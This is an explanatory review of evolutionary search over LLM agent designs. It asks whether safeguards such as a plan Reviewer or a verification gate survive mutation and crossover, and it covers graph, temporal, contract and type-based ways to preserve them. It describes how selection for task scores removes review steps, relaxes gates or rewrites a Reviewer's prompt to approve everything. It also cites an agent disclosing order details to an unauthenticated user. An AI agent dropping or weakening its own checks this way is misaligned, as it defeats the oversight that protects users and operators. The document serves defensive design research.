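# Evolutionary search over AI agent designs: whether safety constraints survive mutation and crossover

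## How agent designs are evolved

An AI agent is a large language model and the software that runs it. The model takes in text and returns text. The software determines what text the model receives, which tools it can use (such as a search engine or a command line), in what order the steps run, and which checks an answer must pass before it takes effect. That software is the agent design, and the model is the underlying model. Papers also call the design a scaffold, architecture, workflow or, increasingly in 2026, harness. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) define the harness as including the system prompt, the tool set, the agent loop, the verification gates and the orchestration of all these.

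The same underlying model can run inside many designs, and an engineer can change the design without retraining the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software-repair tasks inside one design and 34% inside another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cautions that part of such a gap can come from how well someone connected the design to the test. One design scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. The paper also notes that a design that helps one model may hurt another. Still, researchers have begun to automate the search for better designs, because the gaps are large and editing software is cheaper than training a model.

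Evolutionary search is one way to find better agent designs. A program keeps a population of designs, makes altered copies and combinations of them, tests the results and keeps the ones that score best. The first designs may include a safeguard, such as a step that reviews a plan before the agent acts on it. Whether the safeguard is still there after fifteen rounds depends on how the program alters, combines and selects designs.

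### The loop

The search starts from seed designs, normally ones that people wrote by hand. *GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) starts with five and breeds two new ones a round for about fifteen rounds. Good seeds help a lot. *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evolves teams of cooperating agents. When the search was seeded with three published arrangements, in which the agents review one another's answers, vote, or debate, the resulting designs solved 49.1% of a set of hard reasoning problems after three steps of evolution per problem. When it started from an empty pool, they solved 33.5% after five steps.

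The program then runs each design on a set of tasks and gives it a score, called its fitness. This is usually the share of tasks solved. In EvoMAS, a language model grades the work instead, and the program subtracts a penalty for tokens and time, weighted by a very small coefficient β. Li, Li and colleagues, in *AgentSwift*, put the cost of evaluating one simple agent on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, at $60. They used 220 scored examples to build a smaller model that predicts how well an untested design will do. Because testing is so expensive, these searches go through tens of designs, while a classical genetic algorithm might go through many thousands.

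Selection determines which designs become parents. A common method is the tournament, which draws a few designs at random and picks the best. Strong designs win more often, but a middling one sometimes wins, which keeps the search from settling on the first decent design it finds.

A variation operator makes a new design, the offspring, from existing designs, its parents. Mutation changes part of one parent, while crossover combines parts of two. In EvoMAS, which has unusually clear rules for both, a mutation may change only one kind of component: the prompts, the underlying model, the tools, or the connections between agents. A crossover copies the whole pattern of connections from one parent and fills the positions in it with prompts, models and tools from both. On the reasoning tasks, about half of the successful mutations edited prompts, just under a third swapped the model, and 18% rewired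 connections.

In the last step, replacement, the program tests the offspring and decides which designs to keep. The simplest rule pools parents and offspring and keeps the N fittest. Other systems keep every design in a growing archive. Yu and colleagues keep a small set of designs, each the best so far for a different weighting of working code against secure code, and let a new design replace at most two of them. The loop then returns to selection.

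In most of these systems, fitness alone determines which designs survive, and fitness is mostly the number of tasks solved. Selection therefore works against a safeguard that lowers the score by even a few points. Yu and colleagues give the example of a design that raises its pass rate by relaxing a verification gate. On the two secure-coding benchmarks they studied, better designs often improved both function and security, but a loop that measures only function cannot detect when security declines.

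### Code, configuration files and graphs

A program can only alter a design that is stored in an editable form. Many systems store each design as ordinary code, usually Python. Code can express anything, including loops and conditions, and language models write it fluently. But it is hard to tell from code alone what an agent will do, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues say that the code language models generate for this purpose often fails to run. The code may also span many files. Yu and colleagues freeze only the small interface that the evaluator needs and let the search change the rest of the repository, including the verification gates.

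EvoMAS stores designs as configuration files. Each file gives every agent's role, model, prompt and tools, and separately lists which agent reports to which. A fixed interpreter reads the file and runs the team. The search can change only what the file has a field for, so it cannot change anything the engineers put in the interpreter.

The third form is the workflow graph, in which nodes stand for model calls, tools and checks, and directed edges carry data or control from one node to the next. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a node by the model it calls, the prompt, the output format, and the temperature, which sets how random the model's output is. *MermaidFlow* (2025) writes such graphs in a diagram language that a program can check before anything runs. Graphs are useful for studying safeguards because a standard algorithm can establish whether every route to one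 node passes through another. However, a bare graph has no natural way to express "do this only if the test failed", so *AFlow* writes the edges in code.

These forms overlap. The reporting list in an EvoMAS file is a small graph, and one can often draw a Python design as a graph, though the drawing may leave out a branch that the code rarely takes.

### Edit rules and language models

The older way to make offspring is to apply fixed edit rules. *EvoFlux* (2026) mutates workflows of tool calls using only six typed edit operations. Because the rules are few and explicit, a person can work out in advance what each might do to a safeguard.

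The newer method is to prompt a language model to rewrite one parent or merge two. The prompt typically includes the parents' source, their scores and some record of where they failed, and whatever text the model returns becomes the offspring. This produces much better guesses than random change, because an edit can target a particular failure, such as an answer in the wrong format, and a merge can adapt two mechanisms to fit together. But there is no list of possible edits to check beforehand, and telling the model to leave the review step alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

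Many systems fall in between. EvoMAS, for example, uses a language model to propose mutations, under a rule that each step should change only one kind of component.

### Where the method came from

Genetic algorithms date from the 1960s and 1970s and evolve strings of symbols through random changes and swaps. Genetic programming, which became popular around 1990, does the same to programs, typically by exchanging branches of their syntax trees. Researchers have only recently applied these methods to agents. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) gave the field its name and much of its vocabulary in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. They split the problem into a search space (the designs the method can represent), a search algorithm that explores it, and an evaluation function that scores the designs the algorithm finds.

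In their own algorithm, Meta Agent Search, a language model called the "meta agent" reads an archive of earlier designs, describes an idea for a new one and programs it as a single Python function inside a framework of under 100 lines. It then checks twice that the idea is new. If the design crashes in testing, the meta agent can try up to five times to repair it, and the design then joins the archive with its score. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes this method as "sample, evaluate, iterate" and puts several other systems in the same category. The method has no separate crossover step, but later designs combined ideas from earlier ones in a way that Hu, Lu and Clune liken to crossover. On a test of school mathematics in several languages, the best designs it found beat the hand-made ones by 14.4%. Their paper lists safety among the things an evaluation function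 might measure, but in the experiments the function measured task performance.

AFlow came out two months later and is not a genetic method. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Every node of the search tree is a complete workflow. In each round the program picks one workflow, has a language model rewrite it, tests the result, and attaches it below its parent with a record of what the change did to the score. It picks workflow *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, out of *n* candidates with probability

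P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α·sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α·sⱼ)

where λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. A fifth of the probability goes to all the candidates equally, and the rest favours high scores. The candidates always include the blank starting template, so the search can begin afresh at any point. There are no tournaments here and no crossover, yet a rewritten workflow is an offspring all the same, and a check that was in the parent can be missing from it. The line between the two families is thin anyway: the tree search in AgentSwift grows new branches by recombination and mutation.

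Since then the searches have moved from short functions to the full software of working agents. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a meta-agent studies the records of past runs, proposes changes to the harness, tests them on a benchmark and repeats the process. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, five iterations of its own version raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 54% to 66%. *Learning from Research* (2026) found that broad permission to edit code can still lead to a series of similar edits, so it mutates and recombines designs module by module, using ideas from published papers. AgentBreeder, by J Rosser and Jakob Foerster, evolves scaffolds through crossover and mutation by a language model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code and saves the successful versions in an archive. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents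 improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a successor that can also change the part that does the rewriting.

Safety has received little attention in this work. Yu and colleagues observe that the earlier systems closest to theirs optimize a single objective and test only whether the agent does its job. They add security as a second score, rather than as a constraint that every accepted design must meet. A search with two scores can keep a design that is weak on security because it functions well, whereas a constraint would rule that design out.

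### A running example

Consider an agent design with three working nodes:

PROBLEM → Planner → Reviewer → Executor → RETURN

PROBLEM and RETURN mark where the task enters and where the result leaves. The Planner and the Reviewer are both model calls. The Planner drafts a plan, and the Reviewer corrects or rejects it. The Executor carries out what it receives by running commands, changing files and sending messages. Every node takes and returns text, so any node's output can be used as input to any other. The constraint is that every path from PROBLEM to the Executor passes through the Reviewer.

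The seed design has only one path, which satisfies the constraint, so the design is compliant. If a mutation adds a node between the Planner and the Reviewer to look up background facts, the offspring is still compliant. If another mutation connects the Planner directly to the Executor, the offspring is not compliant, but it runs without any error. It could easily have higher fitness, because it saves a model call and the Reviewer no longer holds up plans that would have worked.

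A mutation could also leave the wiring unchanged but edit the Reviewer's prompt so that it approves any plan that looks complete. Every path to the Executor would still pass through the Reviewer. This is a realistic worry because many of the successful mutations in EvoMAS were prompt edits. Yu and colleagues add that a small change to a prompt or a gate can substantially alter an agent's behaviour, and that standard measures of how much two programs differ barely track how differently the agents behave.

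Any search of this kind therefore raises the questions of whether the constraint still holds in the offspring after repeated mutation and crossover and, if it does, whether the agent is safe.

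## What a safety constraint on an agent design can say

The constraint in the running example concerns the route to the Executor. Engineers also write constraints on data types, the contents of a plan, the order of tool calls, leaks of secrets and test scores. A program can check some of these by reading the design, and the result holds for every input the agent could receive. For others, the only evidence comes from running the agent. In general, the more of an agent's behaviour a constraint covers, the harder it is to check.

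### Well-formedness

A design is well-formed if its parts fit together well enough to run. For a workflow graph this usually means that every node lies on some path from PROBLEM to RETURN, and that for every edge (u, v)

T_out(u) = T_in(v),

so that the type of data leaving u is the type that v accepts. A parser can check this without running the agent. The condition doesn't mention any input, so the result holds for all of them.

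The seed design is well-formed, and so is the offspring in which the Planner connects directly to the Executor. Reviewed and unreviewed plans are both text, so both pass a type check.

Papers sometimes use "safety" only for constraints that keep a workflow well formed. *MermaidFlow* describes its method as "safety-constrained" evolutionary programming, and its constraints cover types, node roles and connections. They keep out workflows that would crash, but none of them requires a workflow to include a Reviewer.

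### Required nodes and separated permissions

Structural safety constraints also concern the graph, but they single out certain nodes as dangerous or protective. The main concept is dominance. A node d dominates a node n if every path from the entry to n passes through d. The constraint in the running example is that the Reviewer dominates the Executor:

for every path π from PROBLEM to the Executor, Reviewer ∈ π.

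To check that every path from PROBLEM to the Executor passes through the Reviewer, the checker deletes the Reviewer and searches outward from PROBLEM. If the search still reaches the Executor, the constraint fails, and the route it found is the counterexample. This works even when a loop gives the graph infinitely many paths, because the checker doesn't have to list them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human approval step. Its structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes, and the workflows in the paper's own collection had 5 to 12 nodes.

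Their default check is weaker because it requires only that the graph contain a human node somewhere. A design with an approval step on one branch and the payment tool on another would pass. A specification has to state whether a design must only include a reviewer or must also be unable to act without the reviewer, since the two requirements are easy to confuse.

Another structural constraint limits which tools a single node can combine. If T(v) is the set of tools that node v can use, the constraint might be that no T(v) contains both read_file and send_message. The Executor in the running example changes files and sends messages, so the seed design would probably violate this constraint, and an engineer would have to split the Executor into two nodes. Even then, one node could read a secret and pass it along an edge to the other, which could send it.

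Structural checks cover all inputs because they treat every edge as one the agent might take. This can make them too strict, since they report even routes whose conditions can never be true. They also depend on correct labels. For the LangGraph framework, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in the node's name, so a model call named "human_review" could be counted as a human step.

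### Contracts on inputs and outputs

Dominance guarantees that the process visits the Reviewer, but it places no condition on what the Reviewer returns. A contract does. It consists of a precondition Φ, which describes the inputs it covers, and a postcondition Ψ, which the output must satisfy. For a node or a whole agent f,

for all x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)).

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) imposes contracts of this form on agents that a language model writes, alongside a score averaged over a fixed set of examples. The contracts apply to every valid input, not just the examples used for scoring.

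For the Reviewer, Φ(x) could be "x is a plan in the agreed format" and Ψ could be "the output is either REJECT or a plan whose every command is on an approved list". A few lines of code can check whether one output satisfies Ψ, but showing that all outputs will is harder because nobody can predict everything a language model might return. The usual solution is to wrap the model call in ordinary code that tests each output and substitutes REJECT when the test fails. A program verifier can then prove from that code that the contract holds whatever the model returns.

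Without such a proof, developers fall back on tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, reports that in practice an update must pass a verifier such as unit tests, regression suites or safety checks. A unit test covers only the inputs its author thought of.

A contract is also limited to conditions that a trusted program can evaluate, such as whether every command is on a given list, which excludes judgments such as whether the plan is a good idea.

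### The order of actions

Some violations are visible only in the history of a run. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a shop's customer-service agent that must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test the agent looked up an order and disclosed its details to someone it had never authenticated, although a second model was there to enforce the policy. Looking up an order is a normal thing for this agent to do, and the only fault was in the timing. Slightly simplified, their constraint is:

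for every time t, if the agent opens order o at t, then at some earlier t′ it authenticated a user u, the authentication succeeded, and u owns o.

The last condition is easy to forget. Without it, customers could log in as themselves and read anyone's order.

The matching constraint in the running example is that whenever the Executor runs a plan p, the Reviewer approved that same p earlier. This is stronger than dominance. Suppose a mutation adds a Fixer, which rewrites plans that failed and sends them back:

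Executor → Fixer → Executor

Every path from PROBLEM to the Executor still passes through the Reviewer, so the Reviewer still dominates the Executor. But after the first failure, the Executor runs plans that the Reviewer never received.

A checker can look for such faults before the agent runs. Agentproof turns each rule into a finite automaton, which tracks a run's progress with respect to the rule, and explores every reachable combination of graph node and automaton state. Checking the rule "after an execution, a review must come before the next execution" would reveal the fault involving the Fixer. In one workflow, this method found a missing review step that none of ten randomly generated runs had exposed. The method covers every path, but the graph doesn't contain the plans, so the method can't establish that the Executor runs the plan the Reviewer approved.

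A monitor that works during the run can handle whatever input arrives. Kamath and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to check each tool call the model proposes against the history so far, and block the call if it would break a rule. On customer-service tasks, policy conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5, and the agents also completed slightly more tasks. But because the monitor checks calls only during the run, it doesn't show in advance how often a new design's calls will be blocked.

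How far a monitor can go depends on a distinction that Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made precise. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property P as a set of executions. P is a safety property if every violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can undo it:

if σ ∉ P, then some finite beginning α of σ has no continuation β with αβ ∈ P.

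P is a liveness property if it is never too late to satisfy it:

for every finite α there is some β with αβ ∈ P.

"No plan runs without approval" is a safety property, since a single unapproved execution permanently violates it. "Every task eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. A monitor can never detect a violation of it, because the answer might still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Engineers often replace the liveness part with a deadline, such as "an answer within 20 steps", because a deadline is a safety property and a monitor can enforce it.

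The technical meaning of "safety" differs from the everyday one. Serving requests in the order they arrive is a safety property, even when nobody is in danger. An agent that does nothing satisfies "no plan runs without approval". Banerjee and colleagues note that many programs that satisfy a specification achieve very little on the task, so a search needs the fitness score as well as the constraints.

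### Comparing several runs

Suppose the Executor can read a password file, and the owner wants its outgoing messages to reveal nothing about the password. Even the message "see you at four" leaks information if the agent would have written "five" had the password been different. Nobody can determine that from a single run.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the general concept for such cases. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set T of executions that a system can produce, so whether one execution is acceptable can depend on the others. One version of "no leaks" is:

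for all t, t′ in T: if t and t′ look the same to an outsider at the start, they look the same to an outsider throughout.

In the running example, two runs on the same task with different passwords must send the same messages. Standard temporal logics, which are used to write rules about order, can refer to only one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) describes logics that can refer to several runs at once and a prototype checker for part of one of them.

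Because two runs are enough to refute the version above, a checker can treat two copies of the system as a single system and verify an ordinary safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the same method works with k copies whenever k runs are enough to expose any violation. For conventional code, such a proof can cover all inputs. Language models are harder to check because their output can vary between runs even when the password stays the same. A tester would have to fix the randomness or compare output frequencies over many runs, and the result would cover only the tasks and passwords tried. A cruder option is a structural constraint that allows no path from any node that reads the file to any node that sends messages. This covers all inputs if the graph shows every channel between nodes, but it also rules out much harmless work.

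Hyperproperties are also unusual in that removing behaviour can break them. If every run of a design satisfies a constraint on single runs, so does every run that remains after a mutation prunes some branches. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the constraint that they must not depend on the secret. Prune the first two options and the system always outputs the secret. (The stricter version, in which any two runs must look alike, survives pruning, because fewer runs leave fewer pairs to compare.)

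### Thresholds on test results

A statistical constraint sets a limit on how often the agent fails:

(number of failures on x₁, …, xₙ) / n ≤ 0.01.

For the running example, a tester could plant a destructive step in each of 1,000 plans and require that the Executor carry out at most ten of those steps. A script or a judging model counts the failures. Unlike the structural checks, this test reflects everything that affects the result, including the Reviewer's prompt and the underlying model's judgement, but it covers only the inputs tried.

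The result extends to other inputs only if the test cases are a random sample of what the agent will meet in use. If a design passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. This limit is about 3% for 100 tests and 1.2% for 250, and getting it down to 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) scores the safety of each design on 100 prompts during the search and on 250 held-out samples afterwards. Samples of that size can separate designs whose failure rates differ widely, but even a perfect score would not show that the failure rate is 1% or lower. The calculation doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inputs.

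### Local and global constraints

After a mutation, the program must check whether the offspring still satisfies the specification. A constraint is local if, given a compliant parent, the checker needs to examine only the nodes and edges that the mutation changed and their immediate neighbours. It is global if the checker may need to examine the whole design.

Type matching is local, so when a mutation inserts a node between two others, the checker only has to examine the two new edges. The rule against holding two permissions is also local, and so is a contract on a single node, as long as the contract doesn't change.

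Dominance depends on the whole graph. Suppose a mutation adds an edge from a node called Summariser to the Executor. The edge is harmless if the Summariser can be reached only through the Reviewer, but it is a bypass if the Summariser takes its input from the Planner, even though the edit is the same in both cases. Connectivity is part of well-formedness, but it also depends on the whole graph. One of Xavier and colleagues' workflows had agents taking turns in a loop with no exit, even though each node had a valid outgoing edge.

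Some global constraints are quick to recheck, as the timing of the structural checks shows. Statistical constraints take longer because any edit can change the failure rate. For example, adding one sentence to the Reviewer's prompt doesn't change any structural result, but it makes the old test results unreliable, so the program has to run the whole test set again.

Engineers can sometimes make a global constraint local by putting more information into the types. If the Executor accepts only data of type "reviewed plan", and only the Reviewer outputs that type, then the ordinary check on each edge guarantees that everything the Executor receives comes directly from the Reviewer. This excludes the Fixer loop too, along with some harmless designs, such as one with a formatting step between the Reviewer and the Executor.

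### Well-formed, compliant and safe

A design is well-formed if it can run, and compliant if it satisfies whatever specification its engineers wrote. It is safe if it does no serious harm in use, a condition nobody has expressed as a formula.

The mutation described earlier edits only the Reviewer's prompt, so that the Reviewer approves any plan that looks complete. The offspring still complies with a specification that requires matching types, a Reviewer on every path to the Executor, and approval of each plan before the Executor runs it. If a user asks the offspring to free up disk space, the Planner could propose deleting the company's backups, the Reviewer would approve, and the Executor would delete them without violating any constraint.

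A contract with a list of approved commands might have prevented this loss. But the agent is useless unless the list includes some commands that have real effects, and sending an email or overwriting a file can be harmless or ruinous depending on the context. Xavier and colleagues state that their checks don't cover the content of model outputs.

A design can also violate the specification without being unsafe. For example, one with an edge directly from the Planner to the Executor violates it even if the Executor can only do arithmetic.

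## Mutation that keeps a design within its constraints

People normally write the seed designs, so a search usually starts from designs that satisfy the specification. If nothing in the search protects a constraint, that constraint lasts until a mutation breaks it. How soon that happens depends on how often mutations break it and whether breaking it raises fitness.

### How an unprotected constraint disappears

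Suppose that in each generation a mutation breaks the constraint with probability 0.02, that fitness is the same with or without it, and that no later mutation restores it. A line of descent then keeps the constraint for t generations with probability

0.98^t.

If mutations break the constraint at a rate of 2% per generation, the chance that it survives is 74% after 15 generations, 36% after 50 (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36) and 13% after 100. The constraint can disappear without any selection against it, because mutations can break it and nothing restores it. A 95% chance of keeping it through 50 generations would require a breakage rate of about 0.1% per generation, a twentieth of the rate assumed here.

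Selection can remove it faster. Let p be the share of the population that lacks the Reviewer, and suppose that these designs leave 1.05 offspring for every one that the others leave. In the next generation the share is

p′ = 1.05p / (1.05p + 1 − p).

It follows that p′/(1 − p′) = 1.05 · p/(1 − p), so the odds grow by 5% per generation. If 1% of the designs lack the Reviewer at the start, the odds are 1 to 99, and after 100 generations they are

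1.05^100 / 99 ≈ 131.5 / 99 ≈ 1.33.

The share is then 1.33/2.33, or about 57%. After 150 generations it is 94%.

The two effects also compound. Suppose every design starts with a Reviewer, mutations remove it at the 2% rate, and designs without it have the 5% advantage. After 50 generations, only about 10% of the population still has a Reviewer, compared with 36% from mutation alone.

Searches over agent designs often run for only fifteen or twenty rounds, but selection in them can be much stronger than 5%. A tournament depends only on which score is higher, and the margin makes no difference. If designs without a Reviewer always score slightly higher, a tournament between two randomly drawn designs gives

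p′ = 1 − (1 − p)²,

which nearly doubles p while p is small. It takes the share from 1% to 47% in six rounds and to 72% in seven. Real scores are noisy, so a slightly better design often loses, and in a population of ten or twenty luck matters a great deal. Selection can also work in the Reviewer's favour, if reviewing raises the score. But a Reviewer that exists to stop rare disasters will hardly affect the score when the test tasks contain no disasters.

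### Closure, types and grammars

Genetic programming faced a related problem in its early years, because random changes to a program often produced one that crashed. John Koza, who popularised the method, dealt with this by requiring closure, which means that every function must accept any value that any other function can return. Division, for example, needed a special version that returned 1 when the divisor was zero. Every syntax tree built from such functions runs, so no sequence of mutations can produce a program that crashes.

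The running example already has this kind of closure, so a design without the Reviewer runs without an error. Koza's requirement achieves closure by making almost everything valid. A safety constraint needs a smaller set of valid designs, and mutating any design in that set must still produce another design in it.

Strongly typed genetic programming, which David Montana introduced in the 1990s, gives a type to every constant, variable, function argument and return value. A mutation replaces a branch of the syntax tree with a randomly grown one that is correctly typed and returns the same type. The function above the branch therefore still receives an argument of the right type. If the parent was correctly typed, so is the offspring, and by induction so are all later descendants.

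Types can also protect the Reviewer. Write the seed design as a tree:

Execute(Review(Plan(problem)))

As before, Execute accepts only a "reviewed plan", and only Review returns one. When a mutation replaces the argument of Execute, the new branch must return a reviewed plan, so it must have Review at its top. Mutation can swap the planner, add a lookup step or add a second review, but it cannot produce Execute(Plan(problem)).

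Grammar-guided genetic programming, which Peter Whigham and others developed in the same decade, uses a grammar in place of types. A small grammar for the running example might be:

Design → PROBLEM Draft Guarded RETURN
Draft → Planner | Lookup Draft | Draft Critic
Guarded → Reviewer Executor | Reviewer Formatter Executor

Each line lists what can replace the symbol on its left. A mutation picks one symbol in a design's derivation, such as Draft, and expands it again using the same rules. No rule produces an Executor without a Reviewer before it, so no mutation can either. The grammar also allows one harmless exception that the simple types exclude, a Formatter between the Reviewer and the Executor. The grammar can protect a prompt's wording too, by making it a fixed string that mutation can't change. If the grammar instead allows any text for the Reviewer's prompt, mutation can insert "approve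 everything".

Types and grammars remove the need to test each offspring separately, but the search can never find a good design that whoever wrote the grammar didn't foresee. Both methods were designed for trees, whereas branches in a workflow graph can merge or loop back.

### Graph rules and application conditions

Graph transformation is a precise way to write edits to graphs. A rule has a left side L, which is the pattern to find, and a right side R, which replaces it. To apply the rule, a program finds a copy of L in the graph (a match), deletes whatever is in L but not in R, and adds whatever is in R but not in L. An application condition restricts which matches count. *Automatic Generation of Atomic Multiplicity Preserving Search Operators for Search-Based Model Engineering* (Burdusel, Zschaler and John, 2021) describes the two usual forms: negative conditions, which require a pattern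 to be absent, and positive conditions, which require one to be present. For a rule that adds an edge from a node x to the Executor, a positive condition could require x to be a Reviewer.

Kosiol, Strüber and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Consistency as a Graduated Property*, set out four ways in which a rule can relate to a constraint c. Let G be the graph before the rule is applied and H the graph after it. The two older notions treat a graph as either consistent or not:

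- A rule is constraint-preserving if, in every application, H satisfies c whenever G does.
- A rule is constraint-guaranteeing if, in every application, H satisfies c whatever G was like.

If the seeds satisfy c, it is enough for every rule to preserve c. Every design the search produces will then satisfy c, by the same induction used for typed trees. A rule that guarantees c would have to remove every violation in a design at once, which is too much to expect of a small edit.

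Preservation says nothing about graphs that already violate c, and a preserving rule may make them worse. Kosiol and colleagues wanted to cover searches that pass through invalid graphs, so they defined a consistency index:

ci(G, c) = 1 − (number of violations of c in G) / (number of places in G where c applies).

The index is 1 when the graph satisfies c. For a constraint that only requires something to exist, such as "there is a Reviewer", it is either 0 or 1. The two newer notions use it:

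- A rule is consistency-sustaining if no application lowers the index.
- A rule is consistency-improving if it is sustaining and at least one application to a graph with violations reduces their number.

Every sustaining rule is also preserving, because an index of 1 has to stay at 1.

Because the index is a ratio, it can rise even when a mutation adds violations, which is a problem for safety constraints. Suppose a design has two Executors and one lacks a Reviewer, so the index is 0.5. A mutation that adds two reviewed Executors and one unreviewed Executor raises the index to 0.6 and therefore counts as sustaining, although the design now has two unreviewed Executors instead of one. Kosiol and colleagues changed the definition slightly in a later journal version. *Using Weakest Application Conditions to Rank Graph Transformations for Graph Repair* (Fritsche, Lauer and colleagues, 2024) describes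 that version in terms of the number of violations, which is the better measure when each violation is dangerous in itself.

### Assigning features to classes

Kosiol and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a standard problem in software design. A program has a set of features (methods and data fields), some of which depend on others, and the search must distribute them among classes. Fitness is higher when features that depend on each other share a class, and lower when dependencies run between classes or there are too few classes. The constraints are:

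- c₁: every feature is in at most one class.
- c₂: every class contains at least one feature.
- c₃: if a feature depends on one in another class, it must also depend on one in its own class.

Only c₁ and c₂ come from the original problem. Kosiol and colleagues added c₃ to guide the search towards good solutions. In their example graph, c₃ applies in two places and fails in one of them, so the index is 0.5.

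Of the four mutation rules, one assigns an unassigned feature to a class, and another creates a class and puts an unassigned feature in it. Neither can violate c₁ or c₂, because a negative condition limits each to features that have no class yet. The third, moveFeature, moves a feature from one class to another. If that feature was the only one in its class, the move leaves the class empty and violates c₂. The fourth, deleteEmptyClass, removes an empty class and is consistency-improving for c₂.

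Adding the positive condition that the old class contains another feature is enough to make moveFeature preserve c₂. But if the search starts without empty classes, this condition prevents any from arising, so deleteEmptyClass never finds a match and the number of classes can never fall. If the best solution has fewer classes than the seed, the search can't reach it, even though that solution satisfies every constraint. A compound rule that moves the last feature and deletes its old class in one step fixes this.

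The same thing can happen with agents. If the search replaces a Reviewer through separate deletions and additions, it might have to delete the old one first, leaving a design with no Reviewer. If the operators can't produce that intermediate design, they need to include a rule that swaps one Reviewer for another in one step.

Fritsche and colleagues work on a variant of this problem in which the classes already exist and the search only moves methods and attributes between them. They separate hard constraints, which no edit may violate, from weak constraints, which the search should violate as little as possible. They derive application conditions from the weak constraints. Instead of blocking an edit, these conditions count the violations it would repair or introduce. They prove that the difference between these counts equals the change in the number of violations, so a program can rank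 edits before making any. In their online-shop example, moving the checkout method to another class repairs five violations and introduces none, while moving the method that adds an item to the cart repairs two and introduces three.

An engineer could treat agent designs the same way. "No plan runs without review" would be a hard constraint that blocks any mutation violating it, and "avoid sending the same text to two nodes" would be a weak one that only affects the ranking.

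### Generating the operators from the constraints

Writing safe mutation rules by hand is laborious, and cases are easy to miss. Burdusel and colleagues generate the rules automatically from a description of the problem. Their method handles multiplicity constraints, which limit how many links of a given kind a node can have. In their running example, a team must assign each task to a sprint (a fixed period of work). In case studies, searches with the generated rules did at least as well as those with hand-written rules, and sometimes better.

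Preserving constraints can help a search escape a local optimum, a design that no single edit improves. If the only way out leads through an invalid design, a search that penalises invalid designs may never escape. A mutation operator that makes the whole change in one valid step avoids this problem. *Model-Driven Optimization* (2022) extends generated operators from searches with one objective to searches with several, and *A graph-based framework for model-driven optimization* (John, Kosiol and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to analyse how the properties of mutation operators affect a search.

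Multiplicity and types together can require that the Executor have exactly one incoming edge and that this edge come from a Reviewer. This is stricter than requiring every path to the Executor to pass through the Reviewer, which multiplicity alone cannot express.

*We're Not Gonna Break It!* (Horcas, Strüber and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed measurements. It studies software product lines, which are families of programs that share a set of optional features. Some features require others and some exclude each other, so turning a single feature on or off usually makes a configuration invalid. The paper's mutation operators therefore make each change together with the other changes it needs. In a product line for mobile media software, the operator that turns on SMS transfer also turns on the sending, receiving and copying features it depends on. The operator that turns off one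 screen size turns on one of the other two.

A program generates these operators before the search begins. Horcas and colleagues proved that none of them can turn a valid configuration into an invalid one, and in tests none did. The researchers also compared the resulting search with two established tools, MODAGAME and SATIBEA, which let mutation create invalid configurations and then try to repair them. The comparison covered ten product lines, with 30 runs per tool on each, and the objectives were usability, battery consumption and memory use. The table gives the median hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs the solutions cover (higher is better).

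| Product line | Features | Horcas and colleagues | MODAGAME | SATIBEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wget | 17 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| WeaFQAs | 179 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linux 2.6 | 6,353 | 0.33 | no solution | 0.29 |
| Automotive 2.1 | 14,009 | 0.30 | no solution | 0.02 |

The advantage is small or absent on the simplest problems and very large on the biggest, where only 3% of SATIBEA's solutions were valid. Horcas and colleagues kept most of the other components close to SATIBEA's, so the operators probably account for much of the difference. Their search was also faster in most cases. On the largest product line, it took 19 seconds, compared with 31 for SATIBEA.

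However, the preparation took longer than the search. For three of the ten product lines, generating the operators used the full ten minutes allowed. That is hard to justify for a single search that lasts seconds, but it would matter little for agents, where evaluating one design can cost tens of dollars.

Two limits are more relevant to agents. Before the experiment, Horcas and colleagues removed every constraint more complicated than "requires" or "excludes", which would include any constraint on the route through a workflow. They also kept only one version of each operator to save time, and don't prove that the search can reach every valid configuration. As with moveFeature, operators that produce only valid configurations may still miss some of them.

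Some systems combine graph transformation rules with a separate constraint check. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), an expert writes the mutations as graph transformations and the constraints as graph queries. The program runs the queries on each mutant and filters out those that fail, so the transformations don't have to preserve the constraints.

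### MermaidFlow's rules and checks

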